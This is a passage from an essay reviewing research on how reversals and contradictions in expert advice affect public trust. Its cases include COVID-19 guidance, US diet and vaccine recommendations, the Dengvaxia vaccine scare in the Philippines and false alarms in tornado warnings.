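Epidemiologists also revised their forecasts of infections and deaths as data came in. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments on such forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. According to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, the third experiment dealt with major reversals that followed new scientific findings, and the researchers varied how they described these reversals.

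They write that playing down uncertainty can raise support in the short term, but that reversed projections may weaken that gain "or even reduce scientific trust". Dolan's (2020) report on the study, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, also links reversals to lower public trust in science. There is therefore evidence that revised forecasts can do harm, but not that they always do.

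The other experiments help explain why scientists and politicians might be tempted to overstate their confidence when they need public support quickly, even though later data can more easily contradict a bold projection. When Kreps and Kriner presented the most alarming projections as near certainties, support for using the models to guide policy rose by 21 percent, according to *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a news release from Cornell University. Most of the gain came from people with less scientific knowledge. Messages that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive.

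Kreps and Kriner warn that this approach may backfire in the long run. The warning seems reasonable, but their surveys measured reactions at only one point early in the pandemic. To test it fully, researchers would have to give one group a confident forecast and another a cautious one, let both forecasts fail, and then compare how much each group believed the same forecaster's next forecast.

The experiments also showed that the effect of criticism depended on who made it. When participants read that some Democratic governors had questioned the models, their support for science fell. The same criticism from Republican governors had little negative effect overall and increased support for science among Democrats. In another experiment, a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, reduced support for using the models by 13 percent. Kriner argues that people expected Republicans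 to criticise the models and so learned little when they did, while criticism from a Democrat surprised them. By the same logic, a reversal should carry more weight when it goes against what people think the speaker wants.

### What Americans said about the changes

The experiments show what happens when researchers remind people of a reversal. Tyson and Funk (2022), in *Increasing Public Criticism, Confusion Over COVID-19 Response in U.S.*, studied how people reacted to the real sequence of changes. They surveyed 10,237 American adults for the Pew Research Center in January 2022 and asked how changes in health officials' recommendations for slowing the spread of the virus had made them feel. The table gives the percentage who reported each reaction. Except in the first column, the figures are from January 2022, and each party includes people who lean towards it.

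| Reaction to the changes | All, August 2021 | All, January 2022 | Democrats | Republicans | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They made sense because scientific knowledge is always being updated | 61 | 56 | 74 | 36 | 66 | 26 |
| Reassured that officials were staying on top of new information | 51 | 43 | 62 | 20 | 52 | 14 |
| Wondered if officials were holding back important information | 55 | 57 | 41 | 77 | 50 | 79 |
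| Less confident in the recommendations | 51 | 56 | 40 | 76 | 50 | 76 |
| Confused | 53 | 60 | 53 | 69 | 58 | 66 |

Suspicion was about as common as confusion. 57 percent of Americans suspected that officials were holding back information, so the changes raised doubts about honesty as well as competence. Since 56 percent thought the changes made sense, at least 13 percent must have held both views.

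A single survey like this can't prove that the changes caused the distrust. Someone who already distrusted the CDC could easily name the changes as the reason, and unvaccinated people may have become suspicious of the advice only after rejecting it.

### Why reversals alone don't explain the fall in trust

In March 2020, 79 percent of Americans said that public health officials were doing an excellent or good job of responding to the outbreak. By January 2022, only 50 percent did. The changes in guidance probably don't explain the whole drop, because Democrats and Republicans heard the same changes but reacted very differently. Approval fell from 84 percent to 26 percent among Republicans, but only from 74 percent to 69 percent among Democrats.

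The CDC reversed its mask advice in April 2020. Between March and May, Republicans' approval fell by 16 points, while Democrats' rose by one. Either something other than the reversal affected the two parties differently, or they interpreted the reversal differently. In both cases, political leaders probably contributed. Good Morning America reported that Trump was first seen in public in a mask on 11 July 2020, three months after the White House had recommended masks. Republicans who saw the president ignore the new advice had a reason to doubt it that was unrelated to the CDC's earlier position.

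From August 2021 to January 2022, approval of health officials fell by similar amounts in both parties, 10 points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. The CDC had changed its guidance again during these months, most controversially when it shortened the recommended isolation for infected people in late December. Cases were also surging because of the Omicron variant, and people were tired of the pandemic. Approval of President Joe Biden, state and local politicians, and hospitals fell by 4 to 7 points over the same period. Health officials lost more approval than these groups, so the changes in guidance may have hurt them in particular, but some of the decline looks like general frustration.

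Trust did not fall everywhere. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* reports a survey of 2,035 people, in which 60 percent said their trust in scientists had not changed since the pandemic began, 33 percent said it had grown and 7 percent said it had fallen. *An anchor in troubled times* found that trust in science in Germany rose in April 2020 and had partly fallen back by November. Germans who saw controversies among scientists as part of scientific progress tended to trust science more. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that trust and distrust both grew during the pandemic, continuing a long-term political split. If so, a national average can hide rising trust in one group and rising distrust in another.

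What people already believe also affects how they respond to admissions of doubt. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, hypothesised that people trust a source less for stating uncertainty when the evidence supports what they already believe. This is plausible because the stated doubt then weakens the reader's own position. A change in advice might similarly please people who had disagreed with the old advice, but it can also leave them angry that the experts took so long, as it did the Facebook user who wore a mask from the start.

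### Change or disagreement?

During the pandemic, people heard experts change their advice and contradict each other. Mainous, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust*, using the 2022 Health Information National Trends Survey. In that survey, 5,842 American adults said how often expert health recommendations seemed to change over time and how often they seemed to conflict with one another. They also said how much they would trust cancer information from doctors, scientists and government health agencies.

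Among people who thought recommendations often conflicted, 61 percent had high trust in government agencies, compared with 82 percent of those who thought they rarely or never did. The gap for change over time was smaller, at 68 percent against 76 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 65 and 82 percent for change, which doesn't match its own table.)

People who notice a lot of change also tend to notice a lot of conflict, so Mainous and colleagues put both perceptions into one statistical model, along with age, income, education and other traits. The odds of high trust in government agencies were 2.86 times as high among people who saw little conflict. Considered on its own, perceived change was also linked to trust, with an odds ratio of 1.55 for people who saw little of it. In the model, however, perceived change had no clear link with trust among people who saw equal amounts of conflict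 (an odds ratio of 0.95, where 1 means no relationship).

This suggests that disagreement among experts may do more damage than change over time, which fits the earlier experiments on expert disagreement. The evidence is tentative because the two perceptions are hard to separate in a single survey. For example, a respondent who remembers the CDC advising against masks and then for them could reasonably say that recommendations "conflict". The uncertainty around the figure of 0.95 is also wide, from 0.62 to 1.46, so a modest effect of change remains possible.

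Trust in doctors was hardly affected. About 95 percent of people had high trust in them whether or not they thought recommendations often changed.

### Do people stop following the advice?

People who say they have lost confidence in an agency may still listen to it. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, happened to run similar experiments before and after the CDC changed its mask advice in the summer of 2021. They asked Americans whether everyone, nobody, or only unvaccinated people should wear masks in indoor public places. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw a note that one of the answers followed the CDC's recommendations.

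In June, about 24 percent of participants without the note chose the CDC's position at the time, that vaccinated people did not need masks. The note raised support by 6 percentage points. In September, the researchers attached the note to the opposite answer, that everyone should wear masks regardless of vaccination. Sixty-eight percent agreed with this without the note, and the note added 1.5 points. With more than 30,000 participants each time, even the smaller effect was statistically significant.

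The CDC could therefore still influence opinion after changing its advice. It had less influence in September, but the reversal may not be the reason. Far more people already agreed with the advice by then, which left fewer to persuade, and the advice was more demanding.

The note also had about the same effect on Democrats and Republicans in both months. This is surprising because by August only 37 percent of Republicans approved of health officials' response to the outbreak, compared with 79 percent of Democrats. When asked about an agency in general, people may express anger at its record or political loyalty, but they may still find a specific recommendation useful. Endorsements from politicians were less effective. In October 2020, when Baxter-King and colleagues told participants that Trump had endorsed a future vaccine, willingness to get it fell by 9 points overall, although it rose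 among strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised willingness by about 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. Among people who were still unvaccinated the following spring, Fauci's endorsement no longer raised willingness, and Biden's reduced it by almost 10 points.

None of these experiments tracked participants' later behavior, so they don't establish that a reversal led anyone to go without a mask or skip a vaccination.

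In Tyson and Funk's surveys, self-reported behaviour did not closely track trust in health officials. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the share of Americans who rated health officials' response as excellent or good fell from 60 to 50 percent, while the share who said they wore a mask in stores all or most of the time rose from 53 to 61 percent. Omicron had made infection more likely, and this seems to have outweighed the loss of trust. Among vaccinated adults, half said that changing guidance had made them less confident in officials' recommendations, yet 64 percent said they would probably get a booster every six months if officials recommended it. So at least 14 percent of vaccinated adults had lost some confidence but were still willing to get boosters. More people might have worn masks or accepted boosters if trust had not fallen, but these surveys can't show how many.

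### The vaccine changes of 2025 and 2026

More recent changes in US vaccine policy are even harder to interpret. In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the CDC reduced its recommendations for every child to vaccines against 11 diseases, down from 17. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, disputed these changes and published its own recommendations.

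When the CDC changed its advice in April 2020, Americans could at least tell what the new advice was. After the vaccine schedule changed, a parent in 2026 who asked which vaccines a child needed could get one answer from the CDC and another from a paediatrician. If Mainous and colleagues are right that conflict matters more than change, this disagreement may harm trust more than the new schedule would have alone. The people in charge had also changed, so parents might see the new advice as a political decision rather than as experts changing their minds.

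The guidance also changed in different directions. In 2020 the authorities moved towards more caution about the virus, while in 2025 and 2026 the government recommended fewer vaccines. Some parents may conclude from this that officials had always exaggerated the need for vaccines. Others may stop trusting the CDC because they still believe its earlier advice. Both groups would tell a pollster that they distrust the agency, but the first would be less likely to vaccinate their children, while the second would follow their doctor and vaccinate as before. To predict what either group will do, pollsters would have to ask whom they trust instead of the CDC.

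## How distrust carries over to unrelated advice: nutrition and vaccines

A parent who stops trusting the CDC on vaccines may also stop trusting it on cancer screening. This is carryover, in which a reversal on one subject affects how people receive advice about another. Carryover matters a great deal for warnings about new technologies. The experts who give these warnings have seldom said anything on the subject before, so any past reversals that weaken the warnings were usually about other subjects. Most research on carryover concerns food, where many people feel that the advice keeps changing.

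### What changed in official diet advice

The US government published its first dietary guidelines in 1980 and has revised them about every five years since. In the first edition, it told Americans to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. In 1990 it capped total fat at 30 percent of calories. It replaced the cap with a range of 20 to 35 percent in 2005, and by 2015 it had dropped total fat from its main recommendations.

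The advice on cholesterol changed more abruptly. The 2010 guidelines advised eating less than 300 milligrams a day, roughly the amount in one and a half eggs. Five years later, the government's scientific advisers concluded that Americans did not need to worry about eating too much cholesterol, and the new edition dropped the 300-milligram limit. It still recommended eating as little cholesterol as possible within a healthy diet, so anyone who concluded that the experts now approved of unlimited eggs was mistaken.

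The dietary guidelines have limited saturated fat to 10 percent of calories since 1990. Kennedy and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, presented the 2025 to 2030 edition as a fresh start in January 2026, but it kept that limit. The new edition recommends more protein and full-fat dairy products, and lists butter and beef tallow among the fats people can cook with, so a reader could easily take it as a reversal on saturated fat. The advice is also hard to follow as a whole, because three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams of saturated fat, and the limit is about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories a day.

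On total fat and cholesterol, then, the authorities relaxed a warning, the opposite of what they did on masks in 2020.

Most studies of nutrition backlash measure how people react to news about single studies, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a government changes its advice. In 2019, for example, one group of researchers linked plant-based diets to a higher risk of stroke, and another concluded that red meat did little harm. Both findings made headlines, but neither changed any official guideline.

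### Confusion and backlash in surveys

Backlash means negative beliefs about a whole field's research and recommendations. Researchers looked for it before it became a common worry. *Is There a Consumer Backlash Against the Diet and Health Message?* reports a 1997–1998 telephone survey of 1,751 adults in Washington State that found no strong evidence of widespread backlash.

Nagler (2014), in *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages*, used a national survey of 631 American adults, who said how much contradictory information they had come across on four topics, including wine, fish and coffee. According to MJA InSight+ (2014), 72 percent reported a medium or high amount. People who reported more were more confused about what to eat and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. People with those beliefs were in turn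 more doubtful about advice that scientists hardly dispute, such as to exercise and eat fruit and vegetables.

Nagler adjusted the link with confusion for general mistrust, age, education and other traits, so a suspicious temperament probably doesn't fully explain it. The link with backlash is harder to interpret because "I have seen a lot of contradictory news about nutrition" and "nutrition scientists keep changing their minds" are nearly the same statement. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, whether or not the news has made them less willing to listen.

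Lee, Nagler and Wang (2018) surveyed Americans in three waves, which is better evidence than a single survey because it makes it easier to tell what came first. People who saw more contradictory information on television and in print became more confused, confused people were more prone to backlash, and people with more backlash ate less fruit and vegetables. Confusion by itself did not predict fruit and vegetable intake, and backlash did not predict how much people exercised. A third factor, such as a growing interest in alternative medicine, could still drive both the exposure to contradictory information and the backlash.

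*Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, Vijaykumar and colleagues' British survey of 676 people, tested the same chain and found that its links held but were weak. Each additional standard deviation of confusion went with 0.39 standard deviations more backlash, and each additional standard deviation of backlash went with eating 0.15 standard deviations less fruit and veg. Multiplying the two gives a drop of only 0.06 standard deviations in fruit and veg for each standard deviation of confusion.

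The British participants heard less conflicting advice from doctors and other health professionals than from any other source. But conflicting advice from professionals was associated with more backlash (0.19), while conflicting advice from family, friends and co-workers was associated with less (−0.13). People may expect their relatives to be wrong about food but hold it against a doctor, though a single correlation can't establish that. The measure of backlash was also rough. Vijaykumar and colleagues accidentally left out one question, found that answers to the rest weren't very consistent with each other, and kept only three questions. One was whether people were tired of hearing what they should and shouldn't eat, and someone who dislikes vegetables could well agree without distrusting anyone.

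### An experiment on low-fat and low-carbohydrate diets

Clark, Nagler and Niederdeppe ran an experiment in February 2018 to test whether contradictory news causes backlash. They recruited 1,001 Americans through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 901, leaving out people who barely looked at the articles or withheld consent. Two of the six groups read one article about the drawbacks of low-carbohydrate diets and one about the drawbacks of low-fat diets, with the order reversed between the groups. Two other groups each read two articles against the same diet. One group read undisputed advice about smoking and sunburn, and the last read nothing. The researchers based the diet articles on real news reports.

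The order of the contradictory articles made no difference, so the table combines those two groups. It gives average answers on five-point scales.

| What participants read | Confusion | Backlash | Intention to eat a low-fat diet | Intention to eat a low-carbohydrate diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article against each diet | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
| Two articles against low-fat diets | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.05 | 2.62 |
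| Two articles against low-carbohydrate diets | 2.64 | 2.80 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Articles on smoking and sun | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 2.45 | 2.63 | 2.93 | 2.84 |

Contradiction clearly increased confusion, but its effect on backlash is much less clear. People who read two contradictory articles scored 0.30 points higher on backlash than people who read nothing, which is about half a standard deviation. But people who read two articles that agreed scored nearly as high, and the difference between the two groups of readers was not significant. Most of the backlash therefore seems to have come from reading bad news about a diet, whether or not the articles contradicted each other.

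The intentions fit this reading. Reading one article against low-fat diets and one against low-carbohydrate diets lowered people's intention to eat a low-fat diet by 0.50 points compared with reading nothing, and reading two articles against low-fat diets lowered it by 0.88. People may simply have believed what they read. But there is a hint of carryover in that people who read only criticism of low-carbohydrate diets were also less keen on low-fat diets than those who read nothing (2.58 against 2.93), even though that criticism should, if anything, have made low-fat diets look better.

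Reading two articles against low-carbohydrate diets also lowered people's intention to eat that diet, to 2.33, well below the two control groups. But Clark and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure between the contradictory group and any other. They suggest that criticism of low-fat diets broke with a longer record, because officials had recommended those diets for decades. That may be right, but their test was also strict, because they counted two averages as different only if the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. On a conventional test, the contradictory group's intention (2.56) would be significantly lower than that of the group that read nothing (2.84, p of about 0.01), so the results for the two diets may not have differed as much as the paper implies.

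Contradictory articles caused less confusion and backlash in people who had already seen a lot of such news, but affected their intentions more. These results came from a set of more than a hundred exploratory tests, so they may not hold up. If they do, people who are used to reversals could seem calm in a survey of attitudes and still be less willing to act.

### Testing carryover directly

The experiment on diets measured intentions only for the diets in the articles. Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, tested whether contradictory news makes people resist later messages on other subjects, using 2,716 US adults from a national panel. In the half of the design that resembles the earlier experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see news stories and social media posts with or without conflict. Both groups saw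 the same series on the same topics, so criticism of a diet could not by itself produce the difference between them, as it could in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

The University of Minnesota's registry entry for *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information* lists the topics as mammograms, a blood test for prostate cancer, vitamin D, carbohydrates, alcohol and breastfeeding. Participants saw the material twice within 28 days in summer 2020. At least a week later, everyone saw three advertisements from real health campaigns promoting fruit and vegetables, exercise and bowel cancer screening, all of which scientists agree are good for people.

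People who had seen the contradictions resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviour the advertisements promoted. This is the best evidence that carryover exists, because the contradictions concerned different topics from the advertisements, the researchers assigned them at random, and the effect lasted a week or more.

The experiment is weaker evidence that carryover is large. With 2,716 participants in two groups, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant, so a significant result could still reflect a small effect. The researchers also did not check whether participants later ate more vegetables or went for screening. The registry lists 6,046 enrolled participants, more than twice the number analysed, and gives no reason for the difference. If many people dropped out between sessions, and those most annoyed by the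 contradictory stories were the most likely to leave, the experiment would understate carryover. Dropout could also have biased the result the other way.

The topics were also fairly close. Someone who has just read that experts disagree about mammograms has some reason to wonder about bowel cancer screening, and advice about carbohydrates and advice about fruit both concern diet. The experiment shows that distrust can spread within health advice, which is a narrower finding than the word "unrelated" suggests.

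### What the path through backlash can prove

Rothman and colleagues also examined why people resisted the advertisements. They measured backlash towards health recommendations and research in general, and included it in a structural equation model, a set of linked equations estimated together. One equation estimates how much the contradictory stories increased backlash, and another estimates how much more people resisted the advertisements when their backlash was greater. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the stories' effect on resistance that runs through backlash. In this experiment, that was most of the effect, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

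Only the first estimate, of the stories' effect on backlash, rests on random assignment. The second, of the link between backlash and resistance to advertisements, could partly reflect temperament, because people who dislike being told what to do will score high on backlash and resist advertisements no matter what they read. Suppose the stories raise backlash by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of backlash goes with 0.5 standard deviations of resistance. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect through backlash of 0.10 standard deviations of resistance. If temperament accounted for half of the second link, the true effect would be 0.05.

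The contradictory stories may also have made people resist for other reasons, such as boredom or a bad mood. A better test would change backlash directly, as Zhu and colleagues did with their bloggers' credibility, and see whether the resistance went away.

If backlash is the cause, a health agency that repairs its general reputation will make people more receptive to all its advice. If people are just tired of health news, a better reputation won't help much, and agencies would do better to send fewer messages.

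### When carryover fails to appear

Jesch (2023), in *Cascade of confusion*, tried to explain why surveys find carryover more consistently than experiments do, but found the same discrepancy again. In one experiment, 200 American adults read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. Reading about both should have caused the most confusion, but the only clear result was that people who read about the risks alone were less confused than the others.

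A survey of 700 people reproduced the path Nagler found from contradictory news to confusion and backlash. But it also found a direct link between reporting more contradictory information and being more willing to follow health recommendations, both established and new. People who care about their health probably read more health news, meet more contradictions and take more advice.

In a final experiment, also with 700 people, contradictory messages increased confusion, backlash and unpleasant feelings compared with neutral ones. They also reduced intentions to follow new recommendations, though this effect was only marginally significant. That last result would be important if other researchers could replicate it. Most people have already made up their minds about vegetables, and a week of bad headlines is unlikely to change them. But they have no settled opinion about a new recommendation,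 such as a warning about a new technology, so they have to rely more on their trust in whoever is making it.

Across these studies, contradictory news reliably makes people more confused and more annoyed with experts, but its effect on what they intend to do is inconsistent. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower people’s desire to share and seek health information* describes an experiment with 3,920 people, in which those who saw conflicting messages were less likely to share health information or look for more. People often check a warning with others before acting on it, so if they talk less about health news, they could be slower to respond even if their trust has hardly changed.

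### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

The experiments expose people to a few articles, but a reversal in the Philippines affected hundreds of thousands of children. In April 2016, the Department of Health began giving a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease, to schoolchildren aged 9 to 14 in the regions with the most cases (*Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, a study of policymakers' experiences). *Dengvaxia controversy* (Fatima and Syed, 2018) reports that more than 800,000 schoolchildren took part.

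In November 2017 Sanofi Pasteur announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. A second dengue infection tends to be worse than the first, and in a child who has never been infected, the vaccine can act like a first infection. The vaccine still protected children who had already had dengue, but the programme had not tested children for past infection, so parents could not tell which group their child was in. The government suspended vaccination within days.

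The reassurance was withdrawn after the injection, when parents could no longer choose. This also raised doubts about officials' honesty. Two doctors at the University of the Philippines, Antonio and Leonila Dans, had warned of this danger in 2016, so parents could suspect that officials had known about it and gone ahead.

Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, were already studying parents in Quezon City when the vaccine was suspended. They held 12 interviews in November 2017 and five focus groups in January 2018. Before the suspension, trust in public health institutions was one reason parents accepted the vaccine. Afterward, parents regretted having agreed to it and trusted public institutions less, though the sample is far too small to show how common this was.

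Heidi Larson and colleagues at the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London, found in national surveys that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82 to 21 percent. These questions were about vaccines in general, so the distrust had spread beyond the dengue vaccine.

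These figures count only people who strongly agree that vaccines are safe, so the other four in five Filipinos had not necessarily come to think vaccines dangerous. A parent who moves from "strongly agree" to "tend to agree" is no longer counted. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* estimates that only 8.9 percent of people in both Japan and France strongly agreed in 2015 that vaccines were safe, although both countries vaccinate most of their children. Even so, such a large change within one country in three years must reflect a real loss of confidence.

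Parents also acted on their distrust. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of caregivers in Cavite province, describes plummeting vaccination rates, followed by outbreaks of measles and of polio, which the country had previously eliminated. The only link between these vaccines and Dengvaxia was that the same clinics and department gave them. The drop in vaccination is the strongest sign that carryover can change behaviour as well as attitudes.

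It is unclear how much of the fall the reversal caused. Measles vaccination had been declining for years before November 2017. The country is spread over thousands of islands, and health workers were short of time, staff and supplies. Measles outbreaks also build up over years of missed vaccinations, so some of the children who caught measles in 2018 and 2019 had parents who missed or refused the vaccine before Sanofi's announcement.

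Politics made things worse. President Benigno Aquino's government had begun the campaign a month before the 2016 election, and by the time of the announcement his successor, Rodrigo Duterte, was in office. Congress held hearings on who was to blame. The Public Attorney's Office, the government's free legal aid agency, carried out autopsies on children and blamed their deaths on the vaccine, while the Department of Health tried to persuade parents to keep vaccinating. After the original reversal, parents now heard officials contradict each other. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, describes how divisive and sometimes false reports fuelled the scare.

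By 2020, after three years, confidence seemed to be recovering. That is quick for a national reputation, but babies who need a measles vaccine can't safely wait that long.

Dengvaxia also shows that the effect of distrust on unrelated advice depends on whether people have come to doubt reassurances or warnings. Filipino parents became too suspicious of reassurances that vaccines were safe, and many readily believed frightening reports about other vaccines. The public in the diet studies, by contrast, has heard too many warnings and started to ignore them. An official announcing a new danger would therefore find the Filipino parents more receptive.

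### From one science to another

How far distrust should spread depends on how much the listener thinks two groups of experts have in common. In the earlier worked example, a reversal lowered the listener's trust in an expert from 0.70 to 0.46. Suppose the listener now hears from an expert in another field, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the two are equally reliable because they share training and institutions, and a three in four chance that their reliability is unrelated. Trust in the second expert should then fall to 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.64. If that expert warned of a harm the listener had thought 10 percent likely, the listener's estimate should rise to about 26 percent, instead of the 28 percent it would have reached without the reversal.

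A sensible listener should therefore carry over very little distrust between distant fields. The danger is that some listeners regard "scientists" as a single body. Their trust in the second expert falls to 0.46, and the same warning raises their probability estimate to only 19 percent.

There is some evidence that people do think this way. Barry Eichengreen, Cevat Giray Aksoy and Orkun Saka (2021) combined a survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. People who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted scientists less and were more doubtful that scientists' work benefits the public, though they thought no less of science itself. The questions were about scientists in general, so their distrust was not confined to epidemiologists. But the study looked at epidemics rather than reversals by experts, and deaths, school closures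 or the fall of a government might lower trust even if no expert changed their mind.

Some writers also link the mad cow crisis to Europeans' later suspicion of genetically modified food. If so, distrust spread from food safety to a new technology, but the two subjects were fairly close, since both involved food and often the same ministries.

None of these studies tests whether a reversal in health advice makes people less likely to believe a warning about a technology such as AI. The furthest carryover shown in an experiment is from topics like vitamin D and mammograms to exercise and vegetables. To test for carryover to technology, researchers could show half their participants the real history of advice on cholesterol or masks, wait a week, and then show everyone the same warning from computer scientists. The experiment would be cheap, and it would need a second version in which the experts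 had first understated the danger.

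## Warnings that are not followed by harm

Researchers have studied false alarms mostly in weather because they can compare people's impressions of past warnings with the actual record. A tornado usually appears within an hour of the warning or not at all, and the weather service records the result. Official diet advice, by contrast, changes every few years, and few people can tell whether it was right.

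### Counting false alarms

Forecasters sort results into four groups. A hit is a warning followed by the event, and a false alarm is a warning without the event. A miss is an event without a warning, and a correct silence is the absence of both. Suppose a weather service watches 1,000 storms, 10 of which produce tornadoes:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 hits | 21 false alarms |
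| No warning | 3 misses | 969 correct silences |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by the event, here 21 out of 28, or 75 percent. The example resembles the record in the United States. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that the National Weather Service warns of about 7 in 10 tornadoes, and that about three in four of its tornado warnings are false alarms.

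A warning service can be useful even if 75 percent of its warnings are false alarms. A service that never issued a warning would have no false alarms and would be right about 990 of the 1,000 storms, compared with 976 in the table, but it would miss every tornado. Under the cost-loss rule, people should respond to a warning that comes true a quarter of the time if responding costs less than a quarter of the loss it would prevent. Estimating the false alarm ratio requires many similar warnings, so the ratio is of little use for a danger as new as advanced AI.

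### Evidence that false alarms weaken the response

The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, is the idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested it in the laboratory for the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. But people can feel less afraid and still take shelter, so later researchers studied people's decisions.

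LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 students play a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Most of the students got advice from a computerised aid. The researchers varied how readily it recommended salt, which changed the number of false alarms:

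| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how often participants followed the advice with how often a control group that never saw it made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

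Participants whose aid gave the most false alarms trusted and followed it less than those whose aid used the correct threshold of 20 percent. In a Society for Risk Analysis news release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people fail to heed weather warnings.

Even this modest result may overstate the effect of false alarms. The two ratios were 68 and 64 percent, a difference few people would notice. The overcautious aid also recommended salt 11 more times, and 9 of those recommendations were false alarms. They came on nights when the chance of freezing was below 20 percent and salting wasn't worth the money. Participants who ignored them may have been using good judgment.

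Participants gave the highest trust rating to the aid with the fewest false alarms, but it had no influence on their decisions. It had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so a participant who relied on it would have paid many penalties.

Half of the participants with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. With the 20 percent threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although the difference in trust was not quite statistically significant. Someone who knows the chance of frost was 25 percent has less reason to think the aid was wrong when the night stays mild. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without showing the probability left compliance almost unchanged, at 1.10.

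The students had only a few dollars of prize money at stake, whereas Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied deaths and injuries in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They found an effect whether they calculated the ratio for different areas or over different periods.

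These effects are large, about the same size as those of warning people earlier. Simmons and Sutter conclude that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

However, the researchers had no data on whether anyone took shelter. False alarms may be more common where tornadoes are hard to see or detect, and those tornadoes could be deadlier for that reason. The researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

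### What people did when the siren sounded

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county, and asked how they had responded. They compared the answers with each county's official false alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. For each 10-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. The first figure implies that if 60 percent of people act in a county with a ratio of 60 percent, about 50 percent would act in a similar county with a ratio of 80 percent.

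The evidence is weaker than it would usually be with a sample of 804, because everyone in a county shares the same ratio and the interviews covered only 17 weather events. A few unusual places could therefore have produced the result. Only 11 percent of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

Lim and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger sample. In the summer of 2016, they ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. The official ratio in participants' counties averaged about 87 percent over the previous five years. Neither this ratio nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people said they had acted on a past alert. For each 10-point increase in the ratio, the odds of acting were 3 to 6 percent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

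Most participants did not resent false alarms. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Embarrassment rose by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale, so few people seem to have felt foolish for taking the warning seriously. Fifty-eight percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions.

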